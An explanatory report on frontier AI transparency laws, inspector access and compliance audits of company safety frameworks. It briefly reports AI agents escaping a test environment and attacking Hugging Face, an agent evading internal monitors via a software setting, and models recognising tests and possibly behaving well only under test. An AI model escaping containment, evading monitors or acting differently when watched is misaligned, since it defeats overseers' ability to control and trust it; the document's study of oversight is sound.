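Some redactions are clearly justified. The results of a biosecurity test might reveal the step at which most novices fail to make a pathogen, and nobody should publish that. Redacting the score is less clearly justified. If a company redacts it and cites cybersecurity, readers cannot tell whether the model did well or badly, and no official has to approve the redaction before publication. However, the company must keep the original, so an investigator can ask for it later.

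A larger gap in the rule is that companies must explain what they redact from a document but not what they leave out when writing it. Because the laws require only summaries of the results, a developer can omit awkward details and have no redaction to justify. A short report with no redactions is therefore probably more worrying than a redacted one.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. These bans are not limited to the two documents or other formal filings, so they seem to cover blog posts and interviews. A statement is exempt only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely announced that a filter blocked every dangerous request, without having looked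 at the test results, would meet the first condition but not the second.

This ban gives a disclosure most of its value. Without it, a framework would be closer to advertising, and investors, customers and regulators would have little reason to rely on it. But only a definite statement can be shown to be false. The company that promised ten attempts on each of 40 networks has broken its promise if it made only three, whereas a promise of "heightened safeguards" where appropriate can hardly be proved false. The ban therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague statements, and only New York's wording, "in detail", clearly favors specific ones.

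The European chapter instead gives the AI Office the unredacted documents. Separately, the AI Act allows the Commission to fine companies that answer its requests with misleading information.

### How real disclosures have fared

Researchers were scoring AI companies' disclosures before SB 53 took effect. The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index rates developers on 100 indicators, including what they reveal about training data, computing power and the use of their models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the lower average does not necessarily mean that the same companies became more secretive. The index measures openness in general, so a company could score well while disclosing little about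 catastrophic risk.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on safety. Its AI Safety Index of December 2025 covered eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had the best overall grade, a C+. No company did better than a D on existential safety, which concerns companies' plans for keeping control of much more capable systems. The grades depend on the panel's judgement and cover companies' conduct as well as their disclosures.

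*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) matches the legal duties more closely. It scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices already found among the twelve would have reached only 52 per cent. Companies commonly failed to put a number on the risk they were willing to accept. SB 53 would not make them do so, since a threshold can describe what a model can do without specifying how likely a disaster is.

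The first public dispute over California's new law, SB 53, arose within about six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had put it in that category as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it qualified. At that level, the framework called for extra safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53.

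OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the model's system card to clarify the intended meaning. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its internal experts.

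The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The state attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

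The critics seem to be right about timing. A rule does little to constrain a company that can decide what the rule means in the same document that announces the release. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the law, because that depends partly on test results and expert judgements that outsiders have not seen. Still, the episode shows that publication does some good. Within days of the release, a small group with no special access could compare two public documents and identify a specific promise to argue about. The group could do this because OpenAI's framework tied named safeguards to a named risk level.

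A second dispute concerns models that no transparency report had to cover. In July 2026 agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. It had not deployed the models, so it did not have to publish the report required at release. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident also fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules.

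California sued OpenAI in November over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public by describing its test environments as secure and closely monitored, and failed to follow its internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

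The caption of the complaint cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. So a company's safety claims can lead to a lawsuit even where SB 53 requires no disclosure. But if the allegation about subpoenas is true, even a prosecutor may struggle to learn more than the company has published.

### Whether publication is enough

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a fast-changing technology. This approach has several advantages. A law that prescribed particular tests would go out of date with them, whereas a duty to publish lets companies replace a test and show others the new one. Compliance takes little extra work, since most leading developers were already writing these documents. The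 duty also turns a voluntary promise into one that a state can enforce, which is how the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex became a legal question.

Critics answer that the decisive details stay confidential and that few people could interpret them anyway. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, complains that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal. Its author works with Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI companies, and so has a stake in the remedy. The description is still fair for California and New York, but less so for Illinois, where auditors will see the unredacted documents from 2028, and for Europe, where the AI Office already sees them.

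The other common objection is that a company can weaken a promise it wrote itself. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53's demands as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. The law makes any such change public, and journalists and rivals will notice. This is some deterrent for a company that sells itself on safety, but it may do little to deter one that is falling behind its competitors. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to set minimum standards that every published framework must meet. This would limit how far companies could lower their promises, but somebody would have to decide what the minimum is, and the science may not yet support a confident answer.

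OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it said the law should go further (Fortune, 2026). An expert quoted in the article suggested that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. That is possible, but it doesn't show whether the rules would be good.

Legislators may have an option between the present laws and a full federal standard. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years. New York has the clearest power to require more detail, because the office that runs the RAISE Act may consider extra publication duties by regulation and may require companies to send it their frameworks. It could, for example, require companies to publish the name of the test, the number of attempts and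 the scoring rule for each threshold. Companies would still set their own thresholds, but an outsider could tell when a model had crossed one.

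## What inspectors get to see

Inspectors can read a company's promises in its published documents. To check whether the company kept them, they need unpublished material, and the amount the company hands over limits what they can conclude.

The company in the earlier example promised to make ten attempts on each of 40 simulated networks. It also promised not to release a model that crossed its threshold until the safeguards were running and the chief risk officer had signed the test report. An inspector's level of access determines how much of this they can check.

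### From the public product to a desk in the building

An inspector with access only to the public product can ask it for help with an attack and see whether it refuses. This needs no special permission, and it can be enough to disprove a claim, for instance if the company says its filter blocks all such requests and one gets through. But a refusal does not show whether the model is unable to help or merely declines to, and the inspector cannot tell from the product whether the company ran the 400 attempts it claims.

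Developers can also give inspectors a private connection to versions of the model that the public cannot use, such as one with the filters switched off. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluations have tested models through some kind of connection. With the filters off, an inspector can measure the model's ability directly, but learns nothing from this about the company's own testing.

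Inspectors need unpublished documents, such as the full test report, the record of the release decision and the incident log, to check whether the published summary left out a bad score and whether the officer signed before or after the release. These documents can also expose poor methods, such as testing a safeguard only against weak attacks. But a document contains only what somebody chose to write down. A test report listing 400 attempts doesn't prove that 400 took place, or that the company didn't discard an earlier set with a worse result.

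Logs are harder to tidy up, provided the inspector chooses which ones to read. If the company cut 20 of the 400 attempts short, a random sample of 40 logs has about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them, while a sample picked by the company might include none. Inspectors can learn from interviews what nobody recorded, such as whether an engineer asked for more time and who refused. But staff may be guarded with inspectors or move awkward conversations to channels inspectors cannot see. Neither logs nor interviews will reveal a model that the company has kept off the list.

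With access to the model's internals and the company's own tools, an inspector can repeat the tests and look for behaviour that the finished model might conceal. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3, which found that the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be under test rose from 2 per cent to more than 20 per cent during one stage of training. A model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. The difficulty is real, though Apollo carries out such evaluations and would benefit from wider access.

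For inspectors, a company's internal tools matter as much as its model. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to attack some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing one software setting disguised the source of an agent's activity and let it evade the monitors. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day.

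Even so, inspectors learn little from three weeks of testing about what a company does afterward. Inspectors with an ongoing presence at the company can check claims about ordinary practice, such as whether safeguards stayed on after release and whether anyone read the alerts. They could still miss a training run on computers they did not know about, which is why the strictest proposals also require accounting for every chip.

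### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to set out how much trust each kind of access can support. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". By this definition, testing only the public product does not count as auditing, however skilfully it is done.

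Under this definition, the auditor checks the company's compliance and also measures it against industry best practice. The scope is broader than catastrophic risk and includes deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error. An auditor might examine the flagship product while a preview version for business partners runs with weaker limits. The company might change a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation might help with it if the user splits it into harmless-looking pieces. Or the company might defend its public service well but not the servers that store the model weights.

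Their four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, run from a short look at one system to verification strong enough for an arms-control treaty.

| Level | Typical time and access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | Already |
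| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; a partial view of the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across several teams | The auditor repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; every model, training data, all relevant decisions, automated monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring or the chips | Perhaps early 2027, if heavy investment began soon |
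| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, tests of hardware, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new ways of cheating | Perhaps late 2027, on the same condition |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

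At AAL-1, the baseline, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call this an audit. An AAL-1 auditor could use the model to attack simulated networks and report what happened, but could not confirm that the company had made its own 400 attempts or obeyed its release rule. The yearly compliance audits that Illinois will require from 2028 therefore seem to need something close to AAL-2, since their purpose is to establish whether a company did what it said.

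Real audits are also unlikely to fit the scale neatly, because time, depth of access and breadth don't always increase together as they do on the scale. METR's visit to Anthropic, for example, gave one evaluator deep access to a few systems, with a three-week limit. A single number would describe that visit poorly, and readers would learn more from a list of what the evaluator saw.

### Keeping the company's secrets

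Developers have good reasons to limit access, since a leak could expose the weights or show outsiders how to get around the safeguards. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe the resulting stalemate, in which developers restrict access out of concern for security and evaluators lack the information they need. They wrote their framework for the London defence think tank RUSI, with Google's support, and based it on workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators.

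The RUSI framework grades access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, the evaluator can only put questions to the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and perhaps permission to fine-tune it. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the weights, the training data and the development records.

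Hurel and colleagues then match the kinds of access to seven security risks:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of the methods behind it;
- tampering with it;
- bypassing of its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen passwords or other credentials;
- access that stays open after the work has ended.

Matching risks to access in this way lets a developer choose a specific protection instead of refusing a request. Word probabilities, for example, can help a rival train a copy of the model, so a developer might provide them but cap the number of queries. An evaluator reading the minutes of a release decision poses no such risk and needs different rules. For all access, Hurel and colleagues recommend the familiar security practices of giving people only what the task requires and ending their access when the task is over.

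Leaks through trusted outsiders happen. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Those researchers had received copies they could keep, but an inspector rarely needs such a copy.

The usual alternative is for inspectors to view the material on the company's premises. They work in a locked room, on computers that the company manages and that record what they open. They sign confidentiality agreements and may have to pass a background check. They cannot take copies away, and a lawyer may review their notes or a third party may hold them. Lawyers in American patent cases already read the opposing side's source code under similar rules, and the European Central Bank's inspectors work from lockable offices with read-only access to a bank's systems.

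Charnock and colleagues argue that deep access can be safer on site than remotely, because nobody has to send credentials over the internet to an evaluator whose own network may be poorly secured. But an inspector in the building will overhear things, and employees may say more than they meant to. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping inspectors physically apart from unrelated work and making them wait before they can join a competitor. They point out that the company's own engineers, who know far more, may be free to do so immediately.

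Inspectors also need to keep their test questions secret. If the company can watch an outside test, it can prepare its next model for the same questions, which makes the test worthless. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments that hide the company's model from the auditor's network and the auditor's questions from the company. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models outside normal production.

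Confidentiality rules protect companies less from legal exposure, because a document shared with an inspector may later have to be produced in court. For example, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Inspectors can agree to warn the company of any such demand and to ask the court for confidential treatment. Charnock and colleagues concede that companies will still have to bear much of this risk, since an inspection is only worthwhile if it can uncover embarrassing information.

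The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill on national standards, would write this bargain into law. A large developer would have to give its compliance auditor timely access to all the records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The developer could limit note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor to keep or remove material, and require that the review take place on its own premises.

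The bill gives more protection to the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that would assess whether the very largest developers' safeguards are adequate. A company's security rules for an IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report must describe any material limit on its scope, access or information.

The bill does not place the same explicit duty on compliance auditors. They must describe their methods and the nature of the information they reviewed, but need not list what they asked for and did not get. This looks like a damaging oversight, because compliance auditors are the ones who may be banned from taking notes. An auditor who reads a log but cannot keep a copy has little evidence if the company later disputes the finding. Having a third party hold the notes would solve most of this problem,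 since the auditor would not keep them but they would remain available as evidence.

### Visits or a standing presence

An inspection with a fixed length is the easiest to arrange, because the company knows how many staff it must spare and the evaluator can plan other work. But the time can run out before the evaluator has finished. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days investigating at OpenAI's offices and needed six. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work and 1.2 million message-board entries to review. They used AI agents for much of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits, and those agents were often unreliable.

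Scheduled visits also give a company time to prepare, so inspectors of food factories and nuclear material sometimes arrive unannounced. Surprise visits are harder at an AI company, where inspectors may need background checks, managed computers and supervised access to sensitive systems. A regulator could arrange these once a year and keep only the date of the visit secret.

Some regulators keep inspectors permanently on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, maintains a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight most important bank holding companies.

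Supervisors can monitor a company continuously without working in its building. British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices, but they receive frequent data, meet managers regularly and can demand documents when something looks wrong. They are effective because they have long familiarity with one company and are free to ask questions that standard forms don't cover. At an AI company, where most of the relevant activity happens on computers, broad rights to information probably matter more than where the inspector works. The main exception is work on the weights and other closely guarded material, which is safer on site.

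Bank and nuclear supervisors have established measures of risk, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor core. No equivalent exists for a frontier model, so a resident inspector at an AI company would have to rely much more on personal judgement.

Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators would get roughly the same access as the company's own risk-assessment staff or senior alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend. The company would have to give them any further information they requested or a specific reason for refusing. Evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. They would start with the company's internal use of AI, where models, permissions and monitoring change too quickly for occasional visits. Two companies have voluntarily promised similar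 access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has committed the company to hosting such a team with ongoing access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has promised independent evaluators employee-like access.

Cost is a fair objection, but the shortage of qualified inspectors is a bigger problem than the money. A $1 million audit would be less than 0.2 per cent of revenue for any company that counts as large under the state laws. Inspecting five to ten frontier developers at the Federal Reserve's 2014 staffing levels would take between 75 and 200 inspectors, and the field already struggles to supply evaluators for short engagements. Not everything needs constant attention, however. Brundage and colleagues would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine training runs and releases as they happen, and use automated monitoring for the fastest changes.

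Inspectors based at a company may also come to side with it, a problem that short visits mostly avoid. Some hope for a better-paid job there. Others spend so long among its staff that they begin to share the staff's view of which risks matter. To guard against this, bank and nuclear regulators rotate their inspectors, and certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined.

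The drawback of rotation is that each new inspector has to learn the company's systems. Where there are too few people to rotate, Charnock and colleagues suggest having the inspector's colleagues outside the company review the findings. Comparing how several companies handle the same problem would also help, because an excuse may seem less reasonable once the inspector sees that competitors didn't need it. Even with these measures, an inspector may grow too friendly with the company. For fast-changing internal systems, though, accepting that risk is probably better than relying on an inspector who sees the company for only three weeks a year.

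### Signs of weak access in a finished report

The wording of an audit report often shows when the auditors had limited access. "The company told us that it tested the model" is a much weaker claim than "we repeated 40 of the company's tests". "We found no evidence" means little unless the reader knows where the auditors looked and for how long. Readers also need to know whether the auditors tested the same version and settings that customers use, and who chose the logs the auditors read.

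Suppose two auditors examine the company that promised 400 attempts. One writes that nothing suggested a departure from the testing procedure. The other writes that the company supplied 60 logs of its own choosing, that all were in order, and that the remaining 340 attempts could not be confirmed. The first report sounds better for the company, but both auditors may have seen the same 60 logs.

METR and Redwood Research disclosed in their report on OpenAI that they could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. They also explained how much the redactions mattered. In a report on several developers, METR acknowledged that it had removed some context without marking every removal, which leaves readers less able to judge the gaps.

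When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. An auditor who was refused the other 340 logs without a satisfactory explanation would count the refusal against the company instead of writing only about the 60. This removes much of the benefit of refusing, though the company needs a quick way to contest the inference when its reason is sound.

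A missing report can also be informative. Charnock and colleagues discuss, but do not recommend, an exit clause that would let a company block publication of the findings while still disclosing the assessment's purpose and dates. If a company announces an assessment and no findings follow, a regulator with the power to request them should do so.

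## Auditing a company against its own safety framework

In a compliance audit, the auditor takes a company's promises, even weak ones, as given and looks for evidence that the company kept them. Some developers have offered to undergo such audits, but Illinois will require them.

### The Illinois mandate

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill, and the House voted 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

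Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, every large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the act. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as large, whichever is later. Section 10 requires a company to follow its own framework and sets rules on transparency reports, redactions, misleading statements and summaries of risk from internal use. The duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so a company could hide an incident from the state and still pass its audit, unless hiding it broke a promise in the framework.

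The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that brings in such experts could therefore qualify. Financial auditors have had settled standards for decades, but Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for how AI companies work with outside assessors as "nascent", so the first auditors will probably have to work out much of the method themselves. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the fee depend on the result.

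The auditor's report must include:

- whether the company has "substantially complied" with section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has put senior staff in charge and given them real authority;
- the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the people who did the work, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
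- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The act does not define "substantially" or "material". Since breaking the framework can lead to a fine, a company has a strong reason to argue that any breach was too small to mention.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Officials may ask to see the report, but the company can redact that version too. This limit is strange because the people who enforce the law may not see everything the auditor found. The drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some full reports anyway, since the act exempts any they hold from freedom-of-information requests.

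The act does not specify what period an audit must cover or when the auditor must finish. Since the Illinois duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, an auditor hired that day would have no record under Illinois law to examine, and the first public report may not appear until 2029. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before then.

Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act, in the July 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives, closely follows the Illinois law, with the same ban on financial ties and on payment that depends on the result, the same 30-day deadline and almost the same list of contents. Audits would start a year after enactment or 90 days after a company qualifies, whichever is later. They would cover only the framework, so they could miss a misleading transparency report. But the bill expressly gives the auditor access to staff and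 systems. The Illinois law mentions only "materials", so an auditor there may have to argue for interviews. The bill is also inconsistent about redactions. One clause gives officials only a redacted audit report, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary a full copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

### From a promise to a finding

Suppose a company's framework contains the sentence "We test each model for biological-weapons assistance before internal use." Two honest people could disagree about whether the company had kept this promise. It is unclear whether a slightly retrained version counts as a new model, and whether the company must finish the test before internal use or only start it. It is also unclear whose use counts, since testers have to use the model to test it.

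The auditor therefore turns the promise into a criterion that gives a yes or no for each model:

> For each model version that anyone outside the training and testing teams used during the year, the company finished its standard biological tests on that version before that use began.

When an auditor puts a company's commitment into testable wording, the wording should not add new duties. An auditor might want a senior biologist to sign every test result, but if the company's framework doesn't require it, a missing signature is not a breach. The auditor and the company should agree on the wording before anyone examines the evidence, because afterwards both will know which reading helps the company. If they cannot agree, the auditor should choose a reading and explain the disagreement in the report.

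The auditor next decides which records would reveal a breach. The auditor needs logs showing when staff first used each version of a model and when its tests finished, with an identifier proving that both logs refer to the same version. A written policy would show only that the company intended to test its models.

The auditor should start with the company's usage log and look for a test to match each model version in it. Starting with the register of tests would confirm that those tests took place but would not reveal a model that nobody tested. Suppose the usage log lists 14 versions, the test register lists 13 of them, and the dates show that the company tested 11 in time. The company then has to explain one version with no recorded test and two that it tested late.

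Interviews can help explain the auditor's findings. The auditor talks to the engineer who runs the tests, the manager who grants access and some of the people who use the models. "When did you last need a model before its tests were finished?" is a better question than "Do you follow the policy?", because people know which answer is expected to the second. The access manager might say, for example, that senior researchers sometimes bypass the testing rule when a deadline is close.

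Staff will not always be so open. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that employees may fear retaliation, worry about their confidentiality agreements or want to protect their pay. The paper suggests private interviews and anonymous surveys.

The auditor then tests the company's internal controls, the procedures and technical barriers that make a breach less likely. Here the main control is an access system that is supposed to block untested models. An engineer registers a dummy model with no test results and tries to open it to staff, and the system blocks the attempt. But the auditor finds from the system's settings and log that 40 people can override the block and that one of them did so for Version C.

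| Version | What the records show | Company's explanation | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven versions | Tests finished before first use | None needed | Promise kept |
| A | Access opened five hours before the tests finished, but nobody used the model in that time | Scheduling mistake | Promise kept, but a weak control |
| B | No tests; the company had lightly retrained a tested model to answer questions about expenses | Staff thought of it as the same model | Minor breach |
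| C | 300 employees used it for nine days before the tests finished | Research deadline; the model later scored low | Material breach |

To judge which deviations matter, the auditor asks how much harm could have followed, whether anyone knew about the breach, and whether it could happen again. Version C was a new and more capable model, a manager knowingly let people use it, and 39 others could have done the same. The low score should not excuse the company, because nobody knew it when the manager opened access. Counting breaches would be misleading, because although the company kept its promise for 12 of 14 versions, or 86 per cent, one of the two failures involved the model whose test mattered most.

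The auditor shows the company a draft and asks for corrections. The company might prove that the retraining data for Version B contained nothing about biology, which would support calling that breach minor. It might also ask the auditor to leave out the finding on Version C because the model turned out to be harmless. The auditor should record that argument and keep the finding. A list of changes made after the company saw the draft would let officials check whether the auditor gave in to pressure.

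The final report could then include this passage:

> The company kept this promise for 12 of the 14 versions in its usage log. It let 300 employees use Version C for nine days before it finished the biological tests, because a manager overrode the access block. We consider this a material deviation. We could not confirm that the usage log was complete.

The company could redact details of the tests from the published copy but would struggle to justify redacting the nine days or the override.

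### How many decisions to check

An auditor should examine all 14 versions, since major releases are few enough to check every one. If only one version broke the rule, a random sample of five would miss it 64 per cent of the time.

Other promises involve thousands of small decisions. A company might promise that a member of staff will review every alert from its monitoring system within 24 hours, and then receive 2,000 alerts in a year. If a fraction *p* of the decisions broke the rule and the auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is:

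1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the breach rate is 5 per cent, each check has a 95 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that ten checks all find nothing is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so the auditor has only about a 40 per cent chance of discovering the problem. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 59 checks.

| Share of decisions that broke the rule | Chance of finding a breach with 10 checks | With 59 checks | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance |
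|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 45 per cent | 299 |
| 5 per cent | 40 per cent | 95 per cent | 59 |
| 20 per cent | 89 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent | 14 |

The formula is accurate only when the sample is small compared with the total. If five out of only 100 decisions broke the rule, 45 checks would be enough for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

A clean sample does not prove that there were no breaches. After 59 clean checks, the auditor can be fairly confident that the breach rate is below 5 per cent, but that still allows for almost 100 breaches in 2,000 alerts. Whether this is good enough depends on the promise being checked, since a few dozen late reviews may not matter much but a few dozen unauthorised copies of model weights would be a disaster.

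The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every breach. If half of the late reviews look punctual because staff closed the alerts without reading them, the visible breach rate falls to 2.5 per cent, and 59 checks have about a 78 per cent chance of finding a breach. Breaches also tend to cluster, for instance in the week before a release. A good auditor therefore estimates the overall rate from a random sample, then checks the periods when staff were most tempted to cut corners, keeping those results separate because they would distort the estimate.

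### What Homewood and colleagues recommend

Homewood and colleagues wrote mainly about audits that companies commission voluntarily, which they call reviews. They expect three benefits. Staff who know a reviewer is coming are likely to follow the framework more closely, outsiders get better evidence than the company's own word, and directors and employees learn what is happening in other parts of the company. Competitors may benefit too, since some companies base their idea of acceptable risk partly on what rivals have released. Much of the evidence for these benefits comes from other industries, so their size at an AI company is uncertain.

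Reviews also have drawbacks. They take up managers', engineers' and lawyers' time, and some of the expense is the same for a small company as for a large one. A reviewer might leak secrets; Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A reviewer who wants to keep a client may also be too lenient, and a false pass could be worse than no review because people would rely on it. Homewood and colleagues think companies can reduce these problems with ordinary auditing methods, such as running an internal review beforehand.

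They set out the options for six decisions: who conducts the review, what evidence the reviewer uses, how the reviewer measures compliance, what the company publishes, what it does about breaches, and when reviews take place. They combine these options into three approaches.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | The same, with an AI evaluation firm | The same, with experts in several fields |
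| Evidence | High-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations, logs and models |
| Measure | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| Publication | The fact that a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for selected outsiders | A summary, with detailed results for selected outsiders |
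| Response to breaches | No delay to any work | Delay certain work until the company complies in a few key areas | The same, for more areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either of the less demanding approaches for a first review. The minimalist version would be inexpensive but would provide little evidence of compliance. Board minutes and organisation charts would probably not reveal that 300 people had used Version C before its tests finished, and the company could still announce that a respected firm had reviewed its compliance. The "more ambitious" version is the least demanding of the three that would have a reasonable chance of finding the breach, but only if an employee mentioned it or an internal report recorded it.

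Illinois requires more public disclosure than even the comprehensive approach, because the company must publish a redacted copy of the whole audit report. But the act does not require a company to delay anything after an audit with bad results. A developer could publish a report of serious breaches in June and release its next model in July, if it accepted the risk of a fine.

Choosing when to audit is harder than it looks in the table. A yearly audit might find in January that a company broke a promise the previous February, long after millions of people had started using the model. A review before each release would catch the problem earlier and make use of companies' tendency to behave well for reviewers. But it could delay the release, which companies would resist. The best arrangement is probably a short check of the essential promises before each major release and a full audit once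 a year.

### What developers have commissioned so far

Companies have promised more compliance audits than they have published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares their commitments. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, promises yearly external audits of its compliance with its framework. OpenAI promises external checks of its security controls and safeguards, but does not promise an audit of whether it follows its framework as a whole.

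Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic will commission a third party about once a year to review whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. Neither Anthropic nor G42 appears to have published the results of such a review.

The closest thing to a public finding came from Anthropic itself, which disclosed that in the first year of its policy it had completed some evaluations three days late and had found some requirements unclear. According to ConductAtlas, a website that uses AI to analyse companies' policies, Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them, but an outside auditor might have found other lapses or judged these differently.

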